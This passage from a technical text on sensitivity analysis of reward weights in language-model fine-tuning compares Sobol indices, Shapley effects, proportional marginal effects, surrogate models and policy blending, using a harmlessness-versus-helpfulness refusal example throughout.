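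The most severe limit is the number of training runs. According to Monteiro and colleagues, estimating a failure probability of about $10^{-r}$ to within 10% takes about $10^{r+2}$ evaluations with plain random sampling. If one setting of the weights in 100 produces an unacceptable model, the analyst needs about 10,000 training runs to estimate that probability, before attributing any of it to individual weights. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing more settings from the region where failures occur, but the analyst must first have some idea where that region is.

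Dangerous behavior can be rare among a model's responses or rare among settings of the reward weights. A model may give a dangerous response to one prompt in 10,000, and measuring that rate takes many responses from each model but no extra training runs. The developer can then compute ordinary Sobol indices for the rate, or for a severity score given to each response. Monteiro and colleagues' arithmetic applies only to a danger that appears at rare settings of the weights.

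Developers choose their reward weights, whereas most engineers cannot control their uncertain inputs, such as the rainfall a flood barrier must withstand. If every failing model lies in one corner of the weight range, a developer can avoid that corner, and a list of the failing settings will be more useful to her than any index. She cannot do this when the uncertainty is about the scale of a reward model's scores, because she does not set that scale, even though it affects the policy exactly as an uncertain weight does.

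## Shapley-style attribution and correlated weights

Sobol indices do not always divide the variance into one share per weight. An interaction between two weights counts in full towards both total indices and towards neither first-order index. Correlation is a worse problem, because if experts who favour a high harmlessness weight also tend to favour a low helpfulness weight, the indices no longer describe separate portions of the variance. The Shapley value gives each weight a single share of a chosen quantity, and the shares always add up to that quantity. The analyst still has to choose the quantity, and researchers have made quite different choices.

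### Dividing a joint result

Shapley published the rule in 1953 for players who can work alone or in groups, called coalitions. A value function $v(A)$ gives the amount that each coalition $A$ earns. A player's share is the increase in earnings when that player joins, averaged over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time.

Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, give a three-player example. Alone, the players earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. Player 1 adds 7 when joining first or second, but only 2 when joining last. Two of the six possible orders put player 1 last, so player 1's Shapley value, the average over all six, is $(4 \times 7 + 2 \times 2)/6$, or 5.33. Players 2 and 3 get 8.33 and 11.33, and the three shares add up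 to 25.

Many orders put the same players ahead of player $i$, so a sum over coalitions gives the same average:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{A \subseteq -i} \binom{k-1}{|A|}^{-1} \big[ v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A) \big]$$

Here $k$ is the number of players, $-i$ means all of them except $i$, and $|A|$ is the size of the coalition.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The shares must add up to what the whole group earns (efficiency). Two players who add equal amounts to every coalition must get equal shares (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything must get nothing (the null player axiom). If the players take part in two games, each player's share of the combined earnings must equal the sum of that player's shares in the separate games (additivity).

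The Shapley axioms guarantee a useful attribution only if the value function measures something useful. For reward weights, the players can be the rewards, changes to the weights, or pieces of information about the weights.

### Switching rewards on and off

Suppose the players are rewards, and a coalition's value is the refusal rate of a policy trained on those rewards alone, minus the refusal rate of the reference policy. Each reward's on/off Shapley value then measures how much that reward contributed to the change in refusal rate that training produced.

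In the running example, with both weights and beta at 1, the four policies have these refusal rates:

| Rewards used in training | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None (the reference policy) | 0.500 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.881 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.269 |
| Both | 0.731 |

Adding harmlessness first raises the rate by 0.381, and adding it after helpfulness raises it by 0.462, so its on/off value is the average, +0.42. Helpfulness lowers the rate by 0.231 when added first and by 0.150 when added second, for an average of −0.19. The two values add up to 0.23, the difference between the fully trained policy and the reference policy.

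Unlike a variance share, an on/off value has a sign, which shows the direction in which a reward pushed the model. It also requires no assumptions about how uncertain the weights are. Computing it requires $2^k$ policies for $k$ rewards. One of these is the untrained reference policy, so five rewards need 31 training runs. On the log-odds scale, the closed form would make most of these runs unnecessary, because each reward adds the same amount in any order (2 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness). One run per reward would then be enough. Tamine and colleagues used the same kind of shortcut to value nine data sources with nine runs.

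Dropping a reward can also change how strongly the remaining rewards affect training. With two rewards under GRPO, dropping helpfulness means that dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the harmlessness weight, so a weight of 0.1 trains the model as hard towards harmlessness as a weight of 10. If the weights must sum to one, dropping a reward means increasing the weights of the others. In both cases, the on/off value combines the effect of removing one reward with the effect of changing the strength of the rest.

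On/off values also don't show which weight the developer should set more carefully. They stay at +0.42 and −0.19 even if the developer narrows the harmlessness weight to either 0.9 or 1.1, which raises the helpfulness weight's share of the variance to 86%. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, draw the same distinction for statistical models, where a parameter can dominate the uncertainty in a prediction even if the variable it multiplies is unimportant.

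### HyperSHAP's games

*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to hyperparameters. It defines several games, each with a different value function, and three of them could apply to reward weights.

The Ablation game compares an old and a new setting of all the hyperparameters. Members of a coalition take their new values, and all other hyperparameters keep their old ones. On/off values are the special case in which every old weight is zero, but a developer will more often want to compare two versions of a model. Suppose she changes the weights in the running example from $w_s = 1$, $w_h = 1$ to $w_s = 1.5$, $w_h = 0.5$, and the refusal rate rises from 73.1% to 92.4%. Changing only $w_s$ gives 88.1%, and changing only $w_h$ gives 81.8%. Averaged over the two orders in which the weights can be changed, the harmlessness weight accounts for 12.8 points of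 the rise and the helpfulness weight for 6.5.

The Tunability game identifies which hyperparameters are worth tuning. A coalition's value is the best performance achievable by tuning its members while the other hyperparameters stay at a baseline. If the developer wanted only to refuse as many harmful requests as possible, and could set each weight anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the best setting would be $w_s = 1.5$, $w_h = 0.5$. From a baseline of 1 for each weight, the game would therefore give the same 12.8 and 6.5 points. The game requires an output for which higher is better. The overall refusal rate does not meet this requirement, because refusing benign questions is a fault.

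In the Sensitivity game, the value of a coalition is the variance produced by varying its members while the rest stay at the baseline. Wever and colleagues prefer the Tunability game for deciding what to tune. In their example, one hyperparameter has two possible values and another can have many, but each has exactly one value that adds a point to performance. If the second has ten equally likely values, varying it produces a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the first, although setting either one correctly adds the same point. This is a good argument against using variance to decide what to tune. It is weaker for a developer who wants to know how much her doubt about the weights matters, because a value that is unlikely to be right should count for less.

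Wever and colleagues also point out that varying more hyperparameters can reduce the variance in this game, as happens in the running example. Let each weight be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and let the baseline be 1.5 for both. Varying $w_s$ alone gives a variance of 0.0484, while varying both gives 0.0433. The Shapley value for the helpfulness weight is about −3% of the variance, although the weight clearly affects refusals. The value is negative because the baseline fixes $w_h$ at 1.5, where $w_s$ matters most.

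### Shapley effects

Shapley effects avoid that problem by averaging over the other weights instead of fixing them. The value of a coalition is the share of the output's variance that the developer would remove, on average, by learning the weights in it:

$$v(A) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid w_A]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Knowing one more weight can never reduce this value, so no Shapley effect is negative. Knowing every weight removes all the variance, so the effects add up to one. Each effect is the share of the uncertainty in the model's behaviour attributed to one weight.

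When the weights are independent, a weight's Shapley effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it. For the four equally likely models with weights of 0.5 or 1.5, the interaction is 2.8% of the variance. The harmlessness weight gets $0.794 + 0.014 = 0.808$ and the helpfulness weight gets 0.192. Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, argues that effects with a fixed sum make it easier to judge whether one input matters more than another.

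Shapley effects are convenient, but when the weights are independent they give an analyst less information than both Sobol indices do. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, each weight alone accounted for a third of the variance and the interaction for the last third, so both Shapley effects are 0.5. They would also be 0.5 if each weight accounted for half the variance and there were no interaction. Learning one weight removes a third of the variance in the first case and half in the second. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) therefore says that Shapley effects do not precisely identify which input to settle first.

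The additivity axiom can also mislead a developer into averaging the Shapley effects from two sets of prompts to get the effects for the combined set. Averaging works for on/off values if the sets are equally large, but not for Shapley effects, because the variance of an average depends on how the two sets' outputs vary together.

### Two correlated weights

With two weights there are only two orders. If the developer learns weight 1 first, she removes a share $S_1$ of the variance. If she learns weight 2 first, she removes $S_2$, and weight 1 then removes the remaining $1 - S_2$. Averaging gives

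$$\mathrm{Sh}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + S_1 - S_2\big).$$

The derivation does not assume independent weights. $1 - S_2$ is also the total index of weight 1, because it is the share of the variance left when the developer knows weight 2, the only other weight. With two weights, the Shapley effect is therefore always midway between the first-order and total indices.

To see what correlation does, take the log-odds of refusal, $2w_s - w_h$, as the output. Let both weights have normal (Gaussian) distributions with equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$. If each weight has a variance of 1, the log-odds have a variance of $5 - 4\rho$, and the general formulas that Iooss and Prieur give for two Gaussian inputs become

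$$S_s = \frac{(2 - \rho)^2}{5 - 4\rho}, \quad S_h = \frac{(1 - 2\rho)^2}{5 - 4\rho}, \quad T_s = \frac{4(1 - \rho^2)}{5 - 4\rho}, \quad T_h = \frac{1 - \rho^2}{5 - 4\rho}.$$

| | $\rho = -0.5$ | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the log-odds | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| First-order index, harmlessness | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| First-order index, helpfulness | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Total index, harmlessness | 0.43 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
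| Total index, helpfulness | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Shapley effect, harmlessness | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| Shapley effect, helpfulness | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the first-order index of the helpfulness weight is zero even though the weight has a direct effect. If the developer learns that the helpfulness weight should be 0.1 higher than she expected, that change alone lowers the log-odds by 0.1. But because the weights are correlated, she also expects the harmlessness weight to be 0.05 higher, which raises the log-odds by 0.1, so her prediction does not change. Once she knows the harmlessness weight, learning the helpfulness weight removes the remaining quarter of the variance.

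At a correlation of −0.5, a high harmlessness weight tends to come with a low helpfulness weight, and each of these raises the log-odds. Knowing one weight therefore also gives information about the other, so the first-order indices add up to 1.46. The total indices add up to only 0.54, and each is smaller than the first-order index of the same weight, which cannot happen with independent weights.

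Il Idrissi and colleagues use two overlapping circles to illustrate the problem. Each circle represents the variance that one input explains. First-order indices count the overlap twice, total indices leave it out, and Shapley effects split it equally between the inputs. At a correlation of −0.5, the overlap is $0.89 - 0.43 = 0.46$, and adding half of it to each total index gives Shapley effects of 0.66 and 0.34. At +0.5, the overlap is $0.75 - 1.00 = -0.25$. The circles can't represent a negative overlap, but adding half of it to each total index still gives the Shapley effects, 0.875 and 0.125.

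The log-odds have no interaction between the weights, so correlation alone causes every gap between a first-order index and a total index in the table. In the previous set of four models, the weights were independent and interaction caused all the gaps. Shapley effects combine the two causes in one number, which Monteiro and colleagues list as a limitation. An analyst cannot tell from an unexpectedly large effect whether the policy responds to a combination of weights or her beliefs about the weights are correlated.

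The usual pick-freeze estimator also cannot be used when the weights are correlated, because swapping columns between two samples destroys the correlation. It would return the values in the middle column of the table regardless of the true value of $\rho$.

These results concern log-odds, but users experience the rate at which a model answers harmful requests. When that rate is low, it is close to $e^{-(2w_s - w_h)}$, and Owen and Prieur give an exact formula for attributing the variance of an exponential of two Gaussian inputs. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each weight, the harmlessness weight accounts for 0.84 of the variance in the rate, close to its 0.875 for the log-odds. With a standard deviation of 1, it accounts for only 0.72. The log-odds attribution is therefore a fair guide to a rare behaviour when the weights are moderately uncertain, but less reliable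 when they are very uncertain.

With three or more weights, a Shapley effect no longer has to lie between its first-order and total Sobol indices, so a value outside that range does not by itself indicate a programming error. Iooss and Prieur study the output $X_1 + X_2 X_3$, where the inputs have unit variance and $X_1$ and $X_3$ have a correlation of 0.7. The first-order index of $X_3$ is 0.245 and its total index is 0.255, but its Shapley effect is 0.29.

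### Weights that sum to one

If two weights must sum to one, learning either reveals the other, so both first-order indices are 1 and both total indices are 0. A developer who read these indices literally would conclude that each weight explains all the variance, but also that she could fix either one at any value without affecting the output. The Shapley formula assigns each weight $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ of the variance.

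The equal split doesn't depend on the rewards. If the harmlessness reward scored refusing 200 points higher than answering instead of 2, each weight would still get half. Owen and Prieur prove that two inputs always have equal Shapley effects if each determines the other. Their most extreme example is $10^6 x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 10^6 x_2$, where $x_1$ might seem to dominate. They consider equal shares quite reasonable, since the output is a function of $x_1$ alone and equally a function of $x_2$ alone. That is a fair defence, but a developer who reads "50% each" in a results table could easily mistake it for a finding about her rewards, when it follows from the constraint and could have been worked out before training.

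With three weights, the Shapley effects are informative but harder to interpret. If the running example also includes a conciseness reward that scores refusing and answering equally, the log-odds are still $2w_s - w_h$. If all combinations of three positive weights that sum to one are equally likely, the first-order indices are 0.89 for harmlessness, 0.57 for helpfulness and 0.04 for conciseness. Any two weights determine the third, so all three total indices are zero. The Shapley effects are 0.53, 0.37 and 0.10, in the same order.

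The conciseness weight is credited with a tenth of the variance even though its reward cannot distinguish refusing from answering. Most of this credit comes from the orders in which the developer learns it second. For example, if she already knows the helpfulness weight, learning the conciseness weight reveals the harmlessness weight and removes the remaining 43% of the variance. The credit is partly justified, because the weights have a fixed sum and a higher conciseness weight leaves less for the other two rewards. Using independent log-ratios of the weights avoids the problem.

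A milder constraint can also change the shares substantially. Suppose the developer rules out the model with both weights at 1.5, perhaps because training was unstable there, and considers the other three models equally likely. Their refusal rates are 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. The first-order indices become 0.80 and 0.70, so the Shapley effects are 0.55 for harmlessness and 0.45 for helpfulness, compared with 0.81 and 0.19 with all four models. The policy responds to the weights as before, but a helpfulness weight of 1.5 now means that the harmlessness weight must be 0.5, so knowing the helpfulness weight reveals much more about the refusal rate.

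### Credit for a weight that does nothing

The most serious complaint about Shapley effects concerns a weight that has no influence on the output at all. Suppose the log-odds depend only on weight 1, and weight 2 has a correlation of $\rho$ with it. For Gaussian weights, learning weight 1 removes all the variance and learning weight 2 removes a share $\rho^2$. The formula then gives weight 2 a Shapley effect of

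$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \rho^2 - 1) = \frac{\rho^2}{2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9 this is 0.405, so a weight that has no effect on the output gets about two fifths of the variance. At 0.3 it gets less than 5%. The null player axiom doesn't prevent this, because weights get credit for how much knowing them helps predict the output, and knowing weight 2 helps because of the correlation.

Sensitivity researchers call this result "Shapley's joke". It matters most to an analyst deciding which weights she can fix. According to Iooss and Prieur, a Shapley effect near zero shows that she can safely fix a weight, but a weight with a large effect may also be safe to fix. The ordinary total index works better here because it is zero for weight 2 at any correlation short of a perfect one, since nothing remains to be explained once weight 1 is known.

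Owen and Prieur defend Shapley effects mainly by describing the problems with the alternatives. One generalisation of the Sobol decomposition to correlated inputs can give an input a negative importance, which would rank it below an input that does nothing. That method also requires conditions that correlated Gaussian variables and weights that sum to one don't meet. Shapley effects require only that the output have finite variance. They also stay the same if the analyst replaces a weight with its logarithm or changes its units, which is useful when the scale of a reward is arbitrary.

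A developer deciding what to investigate can defend the 0.405. Suppose weight 2 is the weight on clarity, and her experts' views on clarity closely track their views on harmlessness. If a survey could settle the clarity weight but nothing could settle the harmlessness weight directly, the survey would remove 81% of her uncertainty about refusals. If an index gave clarity no credit, she would have no sign from it that the survey, her only useful option, was worth running.

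The objection is that Shapley effects are not causal. They measure the value of learning a weight, but a developer can also set one. In the earlier example, the two weights have a correlation of 0.5 and the log-odds have a variance of 3. If the developer trains with a helpfulness weight of 1, whatever the right value may be, the harmlessness weight remains as uncertain as before, and the variance of the log-odds rises to 4. The model's behaviour becomes less predictable because the two weights no longer rise together and offset each other. The Shapley effect of 0.125 does not reflect this increase.

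The defence and the objection apply to different decisions. Shapley effects are a reasonable way to choose which weights to investigate, although the first-order index is a more direct measure if the developer can settle only one weight. To choose which weights to fix by decision, she should calculate the variance that would remain, as in the example above. This calculation doesn't require dividing credit among the weights.

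### Proportional marginal effects

Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, propose a different division that gives nothing to a weight with no influence. They start from the total indices, in which such a weight has a value of zero, and average over the orders of joining as Shapley did. But they give the orders unequal probabilities, chosen so that inputs share a joint contribution in proportion to what each is worth instead of equally. For two weights the result is simply

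$$\mathrm{PME}_1 = \frac{T_1}{T_1 + T_2}.$$

Like Shapley effects, proportional marginal effects are never negative and add up to one. If only one of two weights affects the output, its effect is one and the other's is zero, even at a correlation of 0.9. For the log-odds $2w_s - w_h$, the total indices of $w_s$ and $w_h$ are in the ratio 4 to 1 at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1, so their proportional marginal effects are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as for independent weights.

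Ignoring correlation in this way helps us understand the policy, but it discards what the developer knows about how her weights are linked. Herin and colleagues recommend reading Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects together. In one of their examples, the output is $X_1 + X_2$, and a third input is correlated with $X_1$. The third input has a Shapley effect of $\rho^2/4$ and a proportional marginal effect of zero, so an analyst can conclude that it matters only through its correlation with $X_1$. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) applies both measures to estimating organ doses from CT scans.

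The proportional rule is fragile when the correlation is strong. At a correlation of 0.999, it gives 0.8 to the harmlessness weight. At exactly 1, both total indices are zero, and the rule that Herin and colleagues provide for zero values gives 0.5 to each weight. Just below 1, the result is a ratio of two very small numbers, both of which an analyst would have to estimate precisely.

Training noise makes this worse. Suppose only weight 1 affects the output, the correlation is 0.9, and differences between training seeds account for 5% of the variance. The usual estimator adds that 5% to each total index, which gives 0.23 for weight 1 and 0.05 for weight 2. Weight 2, which has no effect, is then assigned $0.05/0.28$, or 18% of the variance, instead of zero. To correct this, the analyst would have to repeat some runs with new seeds to estimate the noise, then subtract it from both total indices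 before taking the ratio.

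## Estimating the indices with few training runs

The pick-freeze estimator needs $N(k+2)$ trained policies, so four weights and an $N$ of 500 require 3,000 policies. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B at eleven settings of two weights, which took 101.94 hours on an A100 GPU, or about 9.3 hours per policy. At that rate, 3,000 policies would take about 27,800 GPU hours, and 40 policies would take about 370.

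With only 40 training runs, an analyst has to predict how most policies would behave instead of training them. She can fit a curve to the policies she has trained, blend their parameters, reuse responses she has already sampled, or train smaller models. Each method can fail differently, and the only real way to check its predictions is to train a few of the predicted policies and compare.

### Screening out weights that do nothing

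An analyst can use Morris's method (1991) to find weights to drop before the main study. She picks a random setting of the weights and trains a policy. She then moves one weight at a time by a fixed step, keeping the earlier changes and training again after each move, until every weight has moved once. This path takes $k+1$ runs for $k$ weights and gives one measured effect per weight. She repeats it from several random starting points to measure each weight's effect with the others at different values.

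For each weight, the analyst computes the mean absolute effect and the standard deviation of the effects. A small mean suggests that the weight has little effect at any setting. A large standard deviation means that the effect depends on the setting, because of either an interaction or a curved response. In the running example with weights of 0.5 or 1.5, increasing $w_s$ raises the refusal rate by 30 or 44 points, depending on $w_h$, and increasing $w_h$ lowers it by 24 or 11 points, depending on $w_s$. The mean absolute effects are 37 and 18 points, which correctly rank $w_s$ above $w_h$.

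Seed noise can spoil the screening because averaging absolute effects does not cancel it. If seeds shift the log-odds of refusal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.71. A weight with no influence would then show an average absolute effect of about 0.56, more than half the helpfulness weight's true effect of 1. An analyst should also look at the signed average, where the noise does cancel.

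Screening is worthwhile when there are many weights. With fifteen weights, four paths take 64 runs, and dropping ten weights makes the rest of the analysis much easier. With four weights, four paths take 20 runs and might remove only one weight, so an analyst with a budget of 40 runs should probably skip screening.

### Fitting a surrogate

A surrogate is an approximation, fitted to a few training runs, that predicts the output at untried weights. It can quickly make the 600,000 predictions that the pick-freeze estimator needs for four weights and an $N$ of 100,000. The indices then have almost no sampling error, and the remaining error comes from the surrogate.

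A Gaussian process is a good first choice for a few dozen runs. It treats the outputs at two settings as correlated, and the correlation is weaker the further apart the settings are. Chauhan and colleagues use the correlation $\exp(-\sum_k \theta_k d_k^2)$, where $d_k$ is the difference in weight $k$ between the two settings and $\theta_k$ is a fitted parameter. If $\theta_k$ is close to zero, weight $k$ hardly affects the prediction. Every prediction comes with a standard deviation, which grows with distance from the trained policies.

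There are two ways to get Sobol indices from the model. The quick way uses only the average prediction and gives a single number per index. The slower way draws many random curves that are consistent with the training runs and computes the index for each, which also shows how uncertain the index remains. With 40 runs, the slower way is well worth the extra computation. The analyst should also add a noise term to the model, because Chauhan and colleagues' version passes exactly through every observed output and, on trained policies, would fit the random variation between seeds.

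Polynomial chaos expansion, another common surrogate, writes the output as a sum of polynomials in the weights, chosen so that the terms are uncorrelated under the assumed distributions. The indices then come straight from the squared coefficients. To see this in the running example, let $a$ be −1 when $w_s$ is 0.5 and +1 when it is 1.5, and define $b$ in the same way for $w_h$. The refusal rate is exactly

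$$0.685 + 0.185\,a - 0.088\,b + 0.035\,ab.$$

The squares of the last three coefficients are 0.0344, 0.0077 and 0.0012. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.794, 0.178 and 0.028, the same shares as before. For four weights, a polynomial of degree two has 15 coefficients and one of degree three has 35, so 40 runs are enough to fit the quadratic but barely enough to fit the cubic.

The third option is functional ANOVA with a random forest. Van Rijn and Hutter (2018) applied it to three classification algorithms on 100 datasets in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets*. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which divides the space of settings into boxes and predicts one value per box. This lets a computer average a tree's predictions exactly over any group of inputs and split their variance into shares in seconds. The method assumes that each input is uniformly distributed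 over its range, so an analyst who treats the logarithm of a weight as uniform should give the forest the logarithm instead of the weight.

Garouani and Barhrhouj (2025), in *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis*, object that functional ANOVA assumes an additive model. That seems mistaken if it means the method ignores interactions, because the decomposition has a component for every combination of inputs. They also object that the method needs a large and representative sample, which is a real problem with 40 runs. The shares describe the variance of the forest's predictions rather than of the trained policies, so they add up to 100% even if the forest has missed half of the weights' effect.

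A Gaussian process works well as the surrogate when the response is smooth, but a random forest works better when the response has a jump. If the response is a rate, it usually helps to fit the surrogate to the log-odds, where the response is closer to linear, and convert the predictions back to rates before computing the indices.

Garouani and Barhrhouj's method needs fewer new runs because it reuses results from earlier ones. It finds datasets similar to a new one, fits a surrogate model to past results on them, and uses Shapley values to divide the predicted performance among the hyperparameters. The method draws on more than nine million evaluated pipelines, but nobody appears to have a comparable archive for reward weights.

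A developer may have a few dozen runs left over from a search for good weights, but a search concentrates on configurations that perform well. *Learning to Design RNA* used such runs to rank 14 hyperparameters and warns that the sample was small and highly biased. In its plots, the forest's average predictions never exceeded about 35% of validation sequences solved, while the best configurations solved almost 90%. A ranking over the whole space may therefore not hold near the configurations a developer would use.

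Chauhan and colleagues tested a method that uses the results so far to choose the next run. An index is a ratio of two variances, and they found that learning either variance quickly does not guarantee a good estimate of the ratio. Their rule, which concentrates on the numerator, generally converged faster than random sampling with few inputs but was no better with many. Four weights are probably few enough to benefit. But a developer who chooses runs one at a time can't train them in parallel.

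Shapley effects are equally cheap once a surrogate exists. For independent weights, Goda gives an algorithm that needs $(k+1)N$ evaluations for all the effects together. It draws two random settings and a random order of the weights, then turns the first setting into the second by replacing one weight at a time. If $F$ is the output at the first setting, and $F^-$ and $F^+$ are the outputs before and after a replacement, that weight receives

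$$\Big(F - \frac{F^- + F^+}{2}\Big)\,(F^- - F^+).$$

Suppose the first setting in the running example is $w_s = 0.5$, $w_h = 1.5$ and the second is $w_s = 1.5$, $w_h = 0.5$. If $w_s$ changes first, the refusal rate goes from 0.378 to 0.818 to 0.924, so $w_s$ receives 0.097 and $w_h$ receives 0.052. The Shapley effects are these amounts averaged over many pairs of settings and orders, then divided by the total variance.

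### Checking the surrogate on policies it has not seen

The analyst should train a few policies at random weights, keep them out of the fit, and compare their measured outputs $y_j$ with the predictions $\hat{y}_j$:

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2}{\sum_j (y_j - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average output. A value near 1 means that the predictions are good, and a value near zero means that guessing the average would do as well. If seed noise accounts for 17% of the variance, even a perfect surrogate scores only about 0.83, and a higher score on a handful of policies is due to luck. She can get a second estimate without extra training runs by leaving out one setting at a time, refitting the surrogate, and predicting the output for the omitted setting.

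Van Rijn and Hutter checked their rankings with a different method that took more computation. They fixed one hyperparameter at each of up to ten values across its range, searched for the best settings of the others, and averaged the results. Fixing a hyperparameter that their method ranked as important reduced performance more. They spread out the fixed values because an important hyperparameter seems unimportant if it happens to be fixed at a good value. The experiment confirms which hyperparameters are worth tuning, which is similar to confirming their shares of the variance but not the same.

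### Interpolating between trained policies

Another way to avoid training is to blend the parameters of policies that already exist. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one pretrained model, train a separate copy on each reward, and average the copies' parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Setting each $\lambda_i$ equal to a reward weight approximates the policy trained at those weights. Four rewards need four training runs, and every further setting requires only sampling responses. In Lee and colleagues' comparison with two rewards, blending took 18.53 GPU hours, while training at all eleven settings took 101.94. Because the coefficients sum to one, changing them varies only the balance between the rewards. An analyst could vary the rewards' overall strength by including the starting model in the blend,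 although Rame and colleagues did not test this.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. Rame and colleagues argue that it works here because copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay close together, in a region where each reward, at any point on the line between them, is at least as high as the linear interpolation of its values at the two ends. They compared the trade-offs from averaging with those from separate training on two summarisation tasks with LLaMA-7b. Averaging did worse on one task (0.367 against 0.340, where lower is better) and better on the other (1.176 against 1.186).

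That evidence is enough for Rame and colleagues' purpose of offering users a range of trade-offs. A sensitivity analysis also needs the trade-offs to occur at the same weights, because two methods that reach the same set of trade-offs at different weights will give different indices. Rame and colleagues report that, for image captioning, setting the blending coefficients equal to the reward weights works in practice. Their test with four reward models on an assistant task covered only the blend with all coefficients equal.

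Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give a small example in which the blend ends up in the wrong place. A model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards are

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2.$$

The best models for the separate rewards are $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, so blending them equally gives $(2, 0)$. The best model for equally weighted rewards is $(2, -0.6)$, because $r_2$ penalises errors in $y$ four times as heavily. The blend and the best model also respond differently to changes in the weights, which affects a sensitivity analysis. If $r_2$ has weight $w$ and $r_1$ has weight $1-w$, the best $y$ is $(1-5w)/(1+3w)$, while the blend gives $1-2w$.

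| Weight on $r_2$ | Best $y$ | Blended $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The best $y$ is 16 times as sensitive to the weight at the top of the table as at the bottom, but the blend has the same slope throughout. An analyst who used the blend would never see the difference. (The running example can't show this problem. If the policy's only parameter is its log-odds of refusal, blending reproduces the closed form exactly.)

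To fix this, Xie and colleagues train the ingredients on mixtures of the rewards. If one ingredient uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other uses the reverse, their equal blend becomes $(2, -0.58)$. This suits sensitivity analysis because the analyst can train the ingredients at the ends of her uncertainty range and blend only between them. Going outside that range is risky. The formula in *Merge and Guide* (2025) gives coefficients of 3 and −2 for reaching a weight of 1 on the first reward from those two ingredients, which would also magnify any difference due to their random seeds.

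Other recent work gives more reasons for caution. *Merge and Guide* observes that a model trained on one reward is not necessarily the best model under that reward, so even the endpoints of the line may be inaccurate. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that if the separately trained models differ too much, the blend can perform poorly on every objective. *LEMUR* (2026) found that blending two policies for a simulated running task gave poor compromises, even though both had started from the same parameters. That test did not involve a language model, and Rame and colleagues had already noted that blending fails for networks trained from scratch.

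Lee and colleagues instead train a single policy that takes the weights in its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training it took 8.95 GPU hours, and by their measures it matched or beat the policies trained separately at each setting. If a developer plans to deploy such a policy, varying the prompted weights directly measures the sensitivity she cares about. The policy is less convincing as a substitute for separate training, since a policy that beats the separately trained ones is not reproducing them. Its response to the prompted weights also depends on which weights were used in training. When Lee and colleagues drew the training weights mostly from the middle of the range, the trade-off between humour and helpfulness collapsed. A sensitivity analysis of that policy would have made the weights look unimportant only because the policy had not learned to follow them.

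Each of these substitutes should be checked by training a policy at a mixed setting, such as the centre of the range, and comparing it with the prediction. If the gap is larger than a change of seed would explain, the substitute has failed at that setting. It may still be useful as a first guess, with a surrogate fitted to the gap.

### Reweighting responses from one policy

The closed form offers a way to predict other policies without touching any parameters. Write it down for the current weights $w$ and for new weights $w'$, and divide one by the other. The reference policy cancels, which leaves

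$$\pi_{w'}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_w(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i (w'_i - w_i)\, r_i(x, y)\Big).$$

The analyst therefore samples $n$ responses to a prompt from the trained policy, scores them with each reward model, and counts response $j$ with weight $v_j$ equal to the exponential above. Her estimate of a property $f$ at the new weights is $\sum_j v_j f_j / \sum_j v_j$, which she then averages over prompts. This is a derivation, and it holds only as far as the trained policy matches the closed form. (Hart and Gremaud's reweighting is a different operation. It counts whole policies more or less heavily, whereas this one counts responses.)

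Suppose the model in the running example, with both weights and beta at 1, gives 73 refusals and 27 answers in 100 responses. Raising $w_s$ to 1.5 multiplies each refusal's count by $e^{0.5 \times 2}$, or 2.72, relative to an answer. The estimated refusal rate is $198.4 / (198.4 + 27)$, or 88%, which is correct.

The usual warning sign is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j v_j\big)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2},$$

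which equals $n$ when all the responses count equally and falls towards 1 when a single response dominates. In the case above it is 90 out of 100, so the estimate is nearly as precise as a fresh sample.

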